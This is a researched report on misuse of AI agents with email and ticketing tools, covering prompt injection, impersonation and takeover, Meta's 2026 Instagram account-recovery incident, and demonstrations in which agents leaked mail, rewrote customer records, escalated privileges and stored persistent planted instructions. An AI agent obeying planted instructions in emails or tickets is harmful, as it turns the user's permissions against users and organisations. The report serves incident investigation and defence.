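# AI agents with email and ticketing tools: kinds of misuse, detecting an incident, and establishing its extent and who is responsible

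## What these agents are and how they come to act for the wrong person

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as write. If a customer asks about a late parcel, a chatbot writes an answer, while an agent with the right connections can look up the order, change the delivery address and email the customer to confirm. Email agents work inside a person's mailbox. Ticketing agents work in a support desk's queue, where each customer request becomes a record, called a ticket, which staff or software update until the matter closes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it takes in input from its surroundings, keeps track of a task over several turns, plans and carries out a sequence of actions, and changes things outside itself through tools or other agents. The last ability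 makes misuse serious. A false sentence from a chatbot does harm only if somebody believes it, whereas an email that an agent has sent is already in the recipient's inbox.

Many people now have such an agent. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026, and after a month and a half more than 10 million people there and in Canada had accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI first offered its rival product, Dots, only to subscribers paying $100 a month, then in December extended it to the $20 plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Both products can access emails, logins and calendar events, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez,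 2026). Most of the figures for support desks come from vendors. Salesforce says its Agentforce product handled 4 million inquiries on the company's own help site and phone line in 15 months, double the volume its human staff handled (Fisher, 2026, *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams*). A survey by the vendor Talkdesk found that 98% of organisations used some kind of AI in customer service, but only 15% used agents across departments to resolve a request from end to end (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026, *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience*). The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May and found that their AI spending had risen 38% while their overall budgets grew 2%. None of these figures shows how many agents have permission to send mail or alter an account, so the number that an attacker could misuse remains unknown.

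### One request, step by step

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending agents, uses an example to show both how an agent works and how it fails. A user asks an email agent to summarise the day's unread messages and draft a reply to each. The model cannot open a mailbox. It can only produce a tool call, which is a request that names one tool and the values to run it with. In this example, the first call fetches the unread messages dated today. Software around the model passes the call to the mail system and adds the text of the returned messages to the model's input. The model runs again on the longer input and produces the next call, perhaps one that saves a draft. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no tool call, at which point the user gets a final answer or a question.

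He and colleagues write the model's input at step t as

H_t = (T_u, A_1 … A_(t−1), O_1 … O_(t−1))

where T_u is the user's task, the A terms are the agent's earlier actions, and the O terms are observations, meaning whatever the tools have returned so far. The model chooses its next action from H_t and nothing else. A stranger's email enters the formula as part of an O term. From that step until the run ends it sits in the same input as the user's request.

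The mail system carries out the call because the agent holds delegated authority, meaning permissions that a user or an organisation has given it. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* explains that ChatGPT's agent, for instance, searches email accounts, calendars and cloud storage through links that OpenAI calls "connectors". OpenAI makes the user confirm consequential actions, but leaves the user to decide how much information to expose. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* has separate sections on connected accounts, write capabilities and administrators' control of what apps may do. An investigator needs to make the same distinctions, since an agent that can only read a mailbox cannot send anything from it.

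The mail system can check whether the agent's permission is valid, but not who wanted the message sent. A reply the user asked for and one a stranger induced both arrive as the same kind of request, from the same account, with the same credentials. The problem is worse with support agents, because their authority comes from the organisation and may extend to every customer's account, while the person typing to them could be anyone.

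### Why a stranger's text can work as an instruction

Software engineers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection, an attack dating from the 1990s in which someone types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so the database can never interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned security staff not to expect the same fix for language models. A model has no separate channel for commands. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data.

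Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make a model follow instructions from someone with no right to give them. An attacker can type the text to the agent, which is direct injection, or plant it in untrusted content for the agent to read, which is indirect injection. Untrusted content is any text the agent reads that outsiders can write, such as inbound email, tickets, attachments and calendar invitations. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. An applicant puts an instruction to the system inside a CV and, when the system reads the CV to score it, steers the result without having access to the system.

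In the notation above, the attacker alters one observation, which alters H at the next step. The user's task and the model don't change. He et al. distinguish a normal run from a hijacked one by what causes a tool call. Normally, the agent calls a tool because of the user's request and takes facts for the call, such as a date or an address, from the emails. When an injection hijacks the run, the agent makes the call because of an email instead.

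That line can be hard to draw, because people want agents to respond to what they read. In an example from He and colleagues, a user tells an agent to read a web page, then write to Alice if the page is in English and to Bob if it is not. The page's language should determine who gets the message. If the agent writes to Carol instead, the page has had an influence that the user never allowed. In a more extreme case, a user tells the agent to complete the to-do list in a file that outsiders can edit. An attacker then needs no injection and can simply add an item to the list. The defence that He and colleagues propose does not try to stop such cases. An organisation that tells its agent to do whatever a ticket asks is in much the same position.

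Developers have tried running detectors over incoming text, training models to give priority to the proper instructions, and marking untrusted passages as data. David C considers all of these attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks it, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. Research continues, but OpenAI, which sells agents, has made a similar forecast. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* quotes the company as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In Fortune (2025), George Chalhoub of University College London said that injection "collapses" the boundary between data and instructions. Another expert there contrasted agents with ordinary web browsers, which treat pages as untrusted by default and only display them.

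### Three routes to misuse

An agent can come to act for the wrong person by impersonation, by planted instructions or by takeover.

In impersonation, a person lies to the agent about who they are. This takes no special text. An attacker can simply claim to be the account holder and ask to change the contact address, a method that worked on human staff long before agents existed. Support agents are the most exposed, because they are designed to take messages from strangers, and because people who ask for help with a lost account often cannot log in to prove who they are. The weakness is in the identity check. If a system outside the model enforces that check, for instance by sending a code to the phone number already on file, and the agent cannot skip it, even a convincing lie fails. In direct prompt injection, the attacker also talks to the agent, but tries to override the instructions given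 by the deployer, the organisation running the agent.

An attacker can plant instructions in text that the agent reads while doing an ordinary task for the user, without ever conversing with the agent. He et al. assume that a realistic attacker does not know what the user has asked for and cannot see the agent's output, and so writes text meant to work across many tasks and systems. They distinguish two outcomes. In the first, the agent makes a tool call that the task never needed, such as a payment during an email summary. In the second, the agent makes only the calls the task required but with values the attacker chose, so that a job to summarise and publish a document ends up publishing the attacker's words. The second is harder to stop, because removing unneeded tools does not help, and harder to find afterwards, because a list of the tools used, without the values, would look normal.

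Planted text does not have to look like a command. In a post on designing agents to resist injection, OpenAI reports that as models became less susceptible to crude instructions, attackers began to add social engineering, or techniques for manipulating people. Its sample email reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring. Such an attack combines an injection with a lie about who is writing and why, so an investigator may find that one message belongs under both headings.

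Attackers take over an agent through its credentials or its user's device. An access token is a stored credential that lets an agent or connected app use an account without a password. Someone who steals one can read or send mail directly. If they do so without using the model, the agent's conversation history will contain nothing unusual. Someone who controls the user's device can give the agent orders as if they were the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) describes research by the firm Manifold Security in which a rogue browser extension made Anthropic's browser agent read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw critical where the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

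### The confused deputy

Part of this problem has an older name in computer security, the "confused deputy". This is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves. For example, a backup program might have permission to read every file on a shared computer. A guest who cannot open the payroll file asks the program to copy it into the guest's folder, and the program does so. The guest hasn't broken a password, and the permission checks have worked as designed, but the program checks only its own permissions and not the guest's.

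Planted instructions fit this description closely. The agent is the deputy, the user's permissions are the authority, and the sender of the email has no authority. Impersonation also fits when a support agent can change accounts that the caller cannot, although the mistake is about who the caller is, and a human clerk could make it too. A stolen access token does not fit, because the thief already holds the authority and doesn't need to trick anyone. The rogue extension is a confused-deputy case within a takeover, because it got the agent to use its own access.

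The distinction affects the remedy. Revoking a stolen token ends that use of it, but a confusable agent is still confusable once somebody reconnects it. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that language models are "inherently confusable", so the organisation has to limit what the agent can do. He advises assuming the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. He also passes on a rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it is processing that party's text. The rule is clear, but an agent reading a stranger's email would lose access to the user's private files and the ability to send email, and much of the appeal of an email agent is that it reads and answers strangers' email.

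In a survey of 116 papers, Chu traced every attack on an agent's tool-running component to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". A principal is a party on whose authority a program acts. Chu classified the papers alone, and the search largely left out conference talks, vendors' advisories and reports from security testers. The finding therefore describes the attacks that academics study, which may differ from those that criminals prefer.

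### Attempts, demonstrations and confirmed incidents

The evidence behind public accounts of these attacks varies widely in strength. An attempt is an attack seen outside research whose effect is unknown. For example, a mail filter may catch planted instructions, but nobody can tell whether an agent followed an earlier copy. A demonstration is a researcher's proof that an attack works. A confirmed incident is an event with real victims.

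In OpenAI's own test of its Atlas browser agent, eWeek reported, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the task was to draft an out-of-office reply. This demonstration showed that the attack worked on that version of the agent, but not how often anyone attempts such attacks. In its post on hardening Atlas, OpenAI also describes a hypothetical email that gets an agent to forward tax documents to an attacker, which is weaker evidence than even an actual attempt.

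Writers often fail to distinguish these grades. Chu introduces three "production incidents", but each describes what an attack *can* do and names no victim, date or organisation. He et al. call the threat "far from theoretical" and cite a report that Microsoft 365 Copilot was vulnerable to injection by email. That report is good evidence of a weakness, but a weakness can exist for months without anyone exploiting it.

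Counting demonstrations as incidents overstates the harm, because researchers choose the target and can adjust an attack until it succeeds. Counting only confirmed incidents understates it, because an event is counted only if the organisation noticed it, kept enough records to establish what happened and made it public. For someone handling a live case, a demonstration against the same product is a good reason to search the logs for that method, but it is not evidence that anyone used it. Only confirmed incidents, such as the one involving Instagram's account-recovery assistant in 2026, show what misuse does to real account holders and how a company responds.

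## A confirmed incident from start to finish: Instagram's account-recovery assistant in 2026

Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, outsiders used an AI support tool at Instagram to reset the passwords of accounts they did not own. Meta, Instagram's owner, puts the number of users affected at no more than 20,225. The case is unusually well documented because Meta's lawyers wrote to several US state attorneys general, whose offices put the letters online. The letters are the best source for what the company did and when, but their explanation of the cause is that of an interested party. Most of what is known about the attackers and the victims comes from the press.

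### What the tool was for

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced a test of an AI support assistant, starting on Facebook, and a recovery process that gave weight to the devices and places an account holder normally used. Meta launched the assistant more widely on 19 March 2026 and promised that it would carry out requests, including password resets, as well as answer questions (Meta, 2026). For most users, it would carry out requests on Facebook immediately and on Instagram later. But Meta had also begun to offer it to people locked out of either service, "starting with select cases in the US and Canada".

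Meta calls the tool "High Touch Support" in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. A locked-out Instagram user could ask it to send a password reset link by email. The system should have compared the address the person gave with the one on file and refused if they differed. It failed to do this properly and sent the link to an address that had never belonged to the account. Whoever received the link could choose a new password. They could then log in unless the account holder had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the holder's phone.

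### From the first misuse to the notice

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it, a span of 45 days counting both dates. Meta's message to users, *Notice of security incident* (2026), has the same dates, but Meta has not published the day the faulty code went live. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a finding by the news site 404 Media that people on Telegram had discussed the weakness since March. They may have meant a different weakness. If they meant this one, the exposure window (the time from when a weakness could first be used until it was closed) was longer than Meta's dates suggest, so 45 days is best read as a minimum.

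The misuse became public on 31 May, the day Meta discovered it. According to Krebs on Security (2026), word spread that day through several Telegram channels that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account during a password reset. Pro-Iranian hackers posted a video of the method. Meta hasn't explained how it discovered the misuse, but the timing makes it likely that the publicity, or the rush of resets that followed, alerted the company after its monitoring had missed the misuse for six weeks. Meta's launch post in March had described an AI system that caught one account takeover by combining three signals, which were a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits. The attackers made their connections appear to come from the account holder's area, which would have weakened the location signal.

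That weekend somebody posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House, unused since 2017, and of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The Obama White House account may not be part of this incident, because Meta confirmed that it was hacked but disputed that this method was used, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also listed the cosmetics retailer Sephora among the victims, and reported that people who had lost accounts could find no way to reach a human at Meta. Other attackers wanted money. Collectors pay for short or common-word usernames, and the hackers claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total, which nobody has confirmed.

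Meta switched the tool off on 31 May and cancelled the reset links it had sent through the faulty path. On 1 June its spokesperson Andy Stone said that the issue "has been resolved". The next day more users reported losing their accounts. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported a Telegram channel's claim that Meta had only hidden a button, and that its servers still accepted the same requests from scripts.

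In its letter, Meta said it had removed the vulnerable code path from its live systems, which contradicts that claim. But it also promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, so "resolved" did not mean that the check had been repaired. On 5 June the tool was off and the check was apparently still faulty. Meta first told users in its notice of 12 June that it had fixed the bug.

The late lockouts could have other explanations. Someone who had already got into an account could have changed its password days later. Meta was also forcing password resets on affected users that week, and to a user a forced reset can look much like an attack. No public evidence shows whether anyone exploited the flaw after 31 May. If anyone did, those takeovers fall outside the dates Meta has given.

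ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) reports that the letters of 5 June went to the attorneys general of California, Maine and Vermont. Nebraska's attorney general also received one. In the Nebraska letter, Meta says it put every potentially affected account behind a checkpoint that required authentication, and told users to choose new passwords. It also promised to review similar recovery processes on its other services. Meta did not know what personal information, "if any", the intruders had seen, but they could have read account holders' direct messages, dates of birth, phone numbers and email addresses.

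The user notice came a week after the letters and twelve days after the discovery. Maine's listing gives 19 June as the date of notification, so either some users heard later than others or Meta moved faster than it had planned. The company did not offer identity-theft protection. The notice added a warning that the intruder might also have entered a Facebook or Threads account linked to the Instagram one. Meta told users that they could rule this out if they had received no email about Facebook and no in-app notification from Threads. Meta had described an "AI-assisted" tool to the attorneys general, but in the notice it blamed "a bug in our account recovery system" and did not mention AI.

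### What the figure of 20,225 counts

Meta's letter to Nebraska sets out who is in the count. A user had to meet all of these conditions:

- someone reset the password through the support tool;
- the account did not have two-factor authentication;
- an unauthorised party had "likely" entered the account.

Meta calls the result an upper bound, because some of the people who got in may have been the rightful owners. For example, an owner who has lost access to his old mailbox might ask the tool to send the link to his new one. The tool's records would then contain an unfamiliar address, a reset and a login, just as they would after a theft.

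The label holds only for the group that Meta selected. "Likely" is a judgement, and Meta has not published how it made it. If Meta wrongly cleared an account that an intruder had entered, the 20,225 does not include that account, and the true number could be higher. Meta has given no lower bound either, so the public record does not show how many of the 20,225 users were victims, beyond the few whose accounts were visibly defaced or who came forward.

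The count excludes some people by design. It covers Instagram users, so a linked Facebook or Threads account does not increase it, even if the intruder read everything there. It leaves out users whose passwords an attacker reset but whose two-factor authentication kept the attacker out, although they were also targets and may have had to recover their accounts. It also leaves out everyone who had written to an affected user, although the intruder could read those private messages.

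Press reports often presented Meta's maximum figure as a minimum. This Week in Security, which had seen Meta's letter, wrote of "at least 20,225 people" in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The Decoder printed both "up to" and "at least" in the same article. SecurityWeek correctly explained that the real number could be smaller because some of the logins may have been legitimate. Before Meta released any figure, Fast Company Middle East's *Hackers found a way to make Meta’s AI hand over Instagram accounts* had put the number in the hundreds.

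The count may cover only the United States or the whole world. ClaimDepot took it to mean Americans only. On Maine's form, Meta entered 20,225 as the total number of persons affected, "including residents", without naming a territory. The state figures are weak evidence that the count includes users outside the United States. Maine has about 0.4% of the US population and Nebraska about 0.6%, so if all 20,225 users were American and spread evenly, about 80 would have been in Maine and 120 in Nebraska. Meta reported 30 and 37, roughly a third of those numbers.

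So the total probably includes people in other countries. Canada, where Meta had also begun offering login help, is too small to explain the difference by itself, since it has only about an eighth as many people as the United States. But the attackers wanted rare usernames, and if few owners of those live in Maine and Nebraska, the figures for those states could be this low even if every victim was in the United States. Meta has not released a breakdown by country, which would settle the question.

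### Whether two-factor authentication held

The count depends on Meta's claim that two-factor authentication kept intruders out, which early reports contradicted. On 1 June, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address let the attackers complete two-factor authentication. Quartz (2026) reported that they could bypass it. Android Authority warned that even two-factor authentication offered no real safeguard until Meta fixed the flaw.

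The later evidence mostly supports Meta. The hackers who posted the video said that the method failed against protected accounts, as Krebs on Security noted at the time, and they had no obvious reason to play down their own discovery. On 10 June Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had triggered resets on protected accounts without getting into them. The confusion may have come from the one-time code that the assistant sent during the reset. It looks like a two-factor code, but the assistant sent it to the address the attacker had just supplied, so it proved only that the attacker could read that mailbox.

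One report may contradict Meta's count, which excludes every account that had two-factor authentication on. The security researcher Jane Manchun Wong said that an intruder had taken a second account belonging to Wong, with a four-letter username, even though it had this protection. The intruder may have used another method, and nobody has published an investigation. If the intruder did use the support tool, Meta was wrong to exclude these accounts, and its count may omit others besides Wong's.

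### Whether the assistant or the check behind it failed

Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" let the wrong addresses through. In Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, a spokesperson said that some internal checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Much of the press blamed the assistant. Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* described attackers "persuading" it, and Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) still blamed it four days after Meta's letter. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots can be tricked in the same way as human support staff.

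Persuasion was the cause only if the assistant had some say in whether a request went through and the attackers' words changed the outcome. The published accounts of the videos contain little sign of this. The attackers typed a short, ordinary request into the support chat, asking for a new email address on the account, and the assistant sent a code to that address. This was impersonation, since they lied about who they were, but they planted no instructions and apparently needed no elaborate story. Since a plain request was enough, the more likely fault is the lack of a safeguard that would have stopped any stranger, however the request was worded.

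The two-factor evidence supports the same conclusion. Attackers could also get the assistant to start a reset on accounts with two-factor authentication, but they failed to get in because the login system required a second factor they didn't have. The assistant was no harder to misuse against these accounts, which were protected by a working check outside the model.

The public facts favour Meta's account of the mechanism, but they don't fully support its statement that the agent was not to blame. Meta had connected a tool that talks to strangers to a function that hands over accounts, with one address check between them. This arrangement made the assistant a confused deputy. Following David C's advice to design as if the attacker could call each of the agent's tools directly would have exposed the danger. The same lie has long worked on human staff, and The Next Web offers no evidence for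 its argument that a human agent would have verified the caller first.

Meta's explanation also leaves a gap. Meta wrote in its letter that the system sent a reset link to an address that did not belong to the account. In the videos, as Krebs on Security and 404 Media describe them, the attacker asked the assistant to link a new address to the account, and the code followed. If the assistant did add the address first, a check against the addresses on file might have passed, because the attacker's address would already have been among them. The fault would then lie partly in letting the assistant edit contact details for someone who had not logged in, and fixing the check alone would not solve the problem. The assistant's instructions, the list of functions it could call and the logs of a few of these conversations would show which version is correct. Meta has made none of them public.

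### After June

No lawsuit or regulatory action over the incident appears in news coverage up to early December 2026, though a smaller case or an unannounced inquiry could easily have gone unnoticed. Meta does not appear to have announced that the tool is back. A November copy of its product page still advertises help for people who cannot log in, limited to select cases in the United States and Canada, and does not mention a suspension. Meta may have quietly relaunched the tool after repairing the check, or may never have updated the page.

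## The kinds of harm a manipulated agent can do

The people who took over Instagram accounts in 2026 misused one permission, the support assistant's ability to send a password reset link. An email agent that can read a whole mailbox, or a ticketing agent that can edit customer records, exposes people to other harms. The seven categories in this section are based on what happens to the victim, because an investigator usually learns the outcome from a complaint or an odd log entry before finding the cause. One attack can fall into several categories. Apart from the Instagram takeovers and a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the cases are demonstrations.

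### Private data sent out

An agent can leak private data if it can read the data and has some way of passing it outside, even without a tool for sending email. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, could read the mail and files its user could open but could not send email on its own. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how an outsider could still extract data from it.

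The attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search could pull in the attacker's email along with internal documents. Text in the email then made Copilot write an answer that caused the employee's software to send a request containing confidential details to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything and would have noticed, at most, what looked like a broken image. Such a leak hurts the employer and anyone whose details are in its files.

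Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May and announced it in June, saying it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The flaw was therefore exploitable for at least about four months. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, though it was real-world only in the sense that it affected a real product. They say the private report and the fix prevented any harm.

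Researchers have since found similar flaws in other products that handle email. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes one in the email app Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one untrusted message in the inbox led the agent to submit the contents of other emails to an online form that the attacker could read. Willison (2026) says the agent submitted dozens of emails, including financial, legal and medical messages. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly. In April 2026 PromptArmor reported a similar leak to OpenAI, whose Codex agent had given away legal correspondence, financial plans and security notifications while sorting a user's mail. OpenAI has also fixed the flaw. In both cases a single hostile message exposed many others, so the size of the loss depended on how much mail the agent could read.

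An agent that is allowed to email only its own user can still leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent send messages to the user's inbox without asking for approval. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that opening such a message could send data to an outside website, including links the attacker could use to download the user's files. A rule that required approval only for mail to outsiders would not have stopped these messages.

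In mid-2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed two flaws that let an attacker put text for Copilot in a link, without needing an email or document to contain it. When someone opened the link, Copilot ran the text as if that person had typed it. The first flaw, SearchLeak, put the inbox and the files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services, at risk, according to TechRadar. Microsoft patched it in early June, before the public disclosure on 15 June (Daily Security Review, *CVE-2026-42824*). Varonis had already used the one-click technique against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt, which Microsoft took from August 2025 to January 2026 to patch. SearchLeak then worked against the business version despite its additional protections, according to The Next Web.

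Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes the second flaw, in which the link made Copilot search the apps the victim had connected to it, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, and send the results to the attacker. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents, dates Microsoft's patch to August 2026. The entry classes CoSnitch as an "AI Incident", and its AI-generated explanation cites the researchers' demonstration as evidence of "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". Incident counts based on such a register will therefore include attacks that had no victims.

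### Accounts taken over

To take over an account through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to reset a password, change contact details, create a login or disclose a code. The takeover harms the account holder first, then anyone who trusts messages from the account. The Instagram takeovers are the confirmed case. An agent that can only read email may also be enough, because mailboxes receive reset links and login codes for other services. A leak like the one from Codex could give an attacker access to accounts at companies that don't use agents.

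The most serious demonstration concerns ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use to handle IT requests and other internal work. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for such software, found that an outsider could impersonate any ServiceNow user whose email address they knew. AppOmni traces the flaw to the connection that outside chatbots and agents used to reach ServiceNow. That connection used the same secret credential for every customer and accepted an email address as proof of identity.

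AppOmni considers the impersonation a fairly small risk on its own, since the attacker could send messages but not receive the replies. It became serious because ServiceNow had shipped an example agent that could create records of any kind, and an attacker posing as an administrator could give it orders. Costello had the agent create a new user with the administrator role, then could reset that user's password and log in normally. The attack needed no planted text because the attacker lied about his identity, as at Instagram.

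ServiceNow gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), its entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The company updated most of its hosted systems on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported the flaw, and also removed the example agent. Customers who run the software on their own servers had to install the fix themselves, so some may have stayed exposed longer. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the company has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation in the catalogue in January 2026.

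AppOmni and ServiceNow differ on which versions of the agent software were vulnerable. AppOmni's list begins at version 5.0.24 and ServiceNow's at 5.0.26, so a customer that ran 5.0.24 or 5.0.25 would need to ask ServiceNow before concluding that it was not vulnerable.

An agent can also give away credentials for accounts it does not control. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports a 2025 demonstration by the security firm Zenity, in which a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, caused the coding tool that read it to give up passwords and access keys from a programmer's computer. A thief could use those keys to enter other systems directly, and the agent's records would show the theft of the keys but not what the thief did with them.

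### Messages and payments sent under a trusted name

An agent that can send mail, post replies or make payments can do so for an attacker. This harms both the recipient and the person whose name is on the message. In OpenAI's Atlas test, for instance, the chief executive would have received a resignation letter that the employee never wrote. Because the agent sends from the real account, its messages pass checks for forged senders.

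The ServiceNow flaw allowed a version of this that needed no AI agent. In one test, AppOmni sent human support staff a message that appeared to come from an administrator and asked them to create an account for a contractor. Staff who believed it would have given the attacker a login. They had little reason to suspect the request, because it came through their employer's own system.

There is less public evidence on payments. The Decoder mentions a hacking competition in which someone tricked a chatbot into transferring $47,000. Participants were supposed to attack the chatbot, so the case is closer to a demonstration than a theft. Still, it shows that attackers can manipulate a model with access to money into paying, and consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots give them many more targets.

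### Tickets, records and access rights changed

An attacker can use an agent's permission to edit records to divert a company's email, even if the agent has no permission to send mail. In another of Zenity's demonstrations, an outsider planted text in a company's Salesforce customer database. A sales representative then asked the Salesforce agent a routine question about recent cases. The agent read the planted text and replaced every customer's email address with one on a domain the attacker controlled. From then on, the company's staff would have sent emails meant for customers to the attacker. Salesforce fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025.

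An agent can also leak data by editing a ticket. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes a June 2025 demonstration by Cato Networks, a security company, against Atlassian's service desk. Atlassian had just released a server that let AI models work with its tickets through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. An outsider, who never accessed this server directly, submitted a support ticket containing instructions for the model. When a support engineer used an AI model to process the ticket, the model followed those instructions with the engineer's permissions and wrote internal data into the ticket. The outsider had opened the ticket, so they could read the data there without anyone sending an email.

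AppOmni had found a similar pattern in ServiceNow. Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and planted instructions in a ticket's description. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could not edit records, so it used a second agent that could. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where the low-privileged user could read them. AppOmni reports that in other tests the same approach gave a malicious user the administrator role and sent confidential records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

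The ticket attack was a separate finding from the impersonation flaw, although Costello found both and CyberScoop covered them in one article about the patch. The October update fixed only the impersonation flaw, which an attacker could exploit without an account or planted text. The ticket attack required a low-level account, planted text and a privileged colleague who set the agent to work. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were working as intended, or, as Costello put it to The Hacker News (2025), that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". It changed only its documentation, leaving each customer to change the settings that allow the attack. Removing the example agent, which appeared in both demonstrations, took away one convenient target, but a customer may have built agents with similar powers.

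### False summaries that steer a human reader

An agent can do this harm with only permission to read and describe a message. Permiso, another security firm, tested this on Copilot's email summaries, and Underhill (2026) reports the results in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*. Text in an email led Copilot to add a false security alert to its summary, sometimes with a link for the reader to verify an account. The damage would occur when the reader acted on the alert, for example by typing a password into a fake page. The agent's log would show only that it had read and summarised one email.

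The same kind of email had different effects in different parts of the software. Outlook's "Summarize" button sometimes detected the attacker's instructions and refused to produce a summary, but it was less predictable with longer, more realistic emails. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to repeat the attacker's text. An investigator trying to reproduce a problem that someone reported therefore needs to know which feature that person was using.

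Andi Ahmeti of Permiso argues that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but don't apply the same suspicion to a summary from their own assistant. That sounds plausible, though Underhill cites no test of how many readers would have followed the false alert. Permiso's researchers stressed that their findings did not indicate widespread exploitation, but some may still have occurred.

A summary can also mislead by what it omits. Support staff often decide which ticket to open first from a one-line description, and planted text could lead the agent to describe a customer's fraud report as a routine billing question. The report could then wait in the queue for days while the fraud continued.

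### Deletion and disruption

An agent with permission to delete can destroy mail or tickets. An agent that can only edit can still overwrite them, which may be as bad if the system keeps no earlier versions. This harms both the organisation, which loses its records, and customers, who lose whatever depended on those records.

The evidence for deletion is weak. AppOmni lists deletion among the actions that its ServiceNow ticket attack made possible, but the attack it describes in detail copied text from one ticket to another, and the stronger agent involved could read, create and update records. ServiceNow rated the impersonation flaw's possible effect on availability (whether people can still use the system and its data) as high. That rating describes what an intruder with administrator rights could do, and does not show that anyone used an agent to delete anything.

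An incident can cause disruption even when nothing is deleted. At Instagram, Meta's own response caused some disruption because people who genuinely needed the recovery tool could no longer use it. An organisation that depends on an agent for most of its support should count the loss of that agent as part of the harm.

### Effects that last or spread

Some agents save notes about a user and read them again in later conversations. If an attacker can plant an instruction in that memory, it remains after the original message has gone. In the CoSnitch research, Copilot summarised a web page and stored the attacker's instructions from it. Varonis found that the instructions remained after the user's password was changed, all sessions were logged out and the device was re-enrolled. Security staff normally take these steps after a break-in, but the steps only control who can log in and do not remove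 the stored text. Varonis says the instructions would persist forever, which presumably means until somebody deletes the memory entry. A patch that blocks new entries may not remove existing ones.

Agents can also pass an instruction on. In ServiceNow's default settings, agents deployed to the same chat channel joined the same team and could find one another, often without the administrators realising it. Listing one agent's tools then gives a misleading picture of what it can do. Suppose a team has n agents, T_i is the set of actions that agent i's tools can carry out, and R_u is the set of actions that the user who started the run is allowed to take. If each agent can enlist the others, an attacker who controls the first one can cause any action in the set

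(T_1 ∪ T_2 ∪ … ∪ T_n) ∩ R_u

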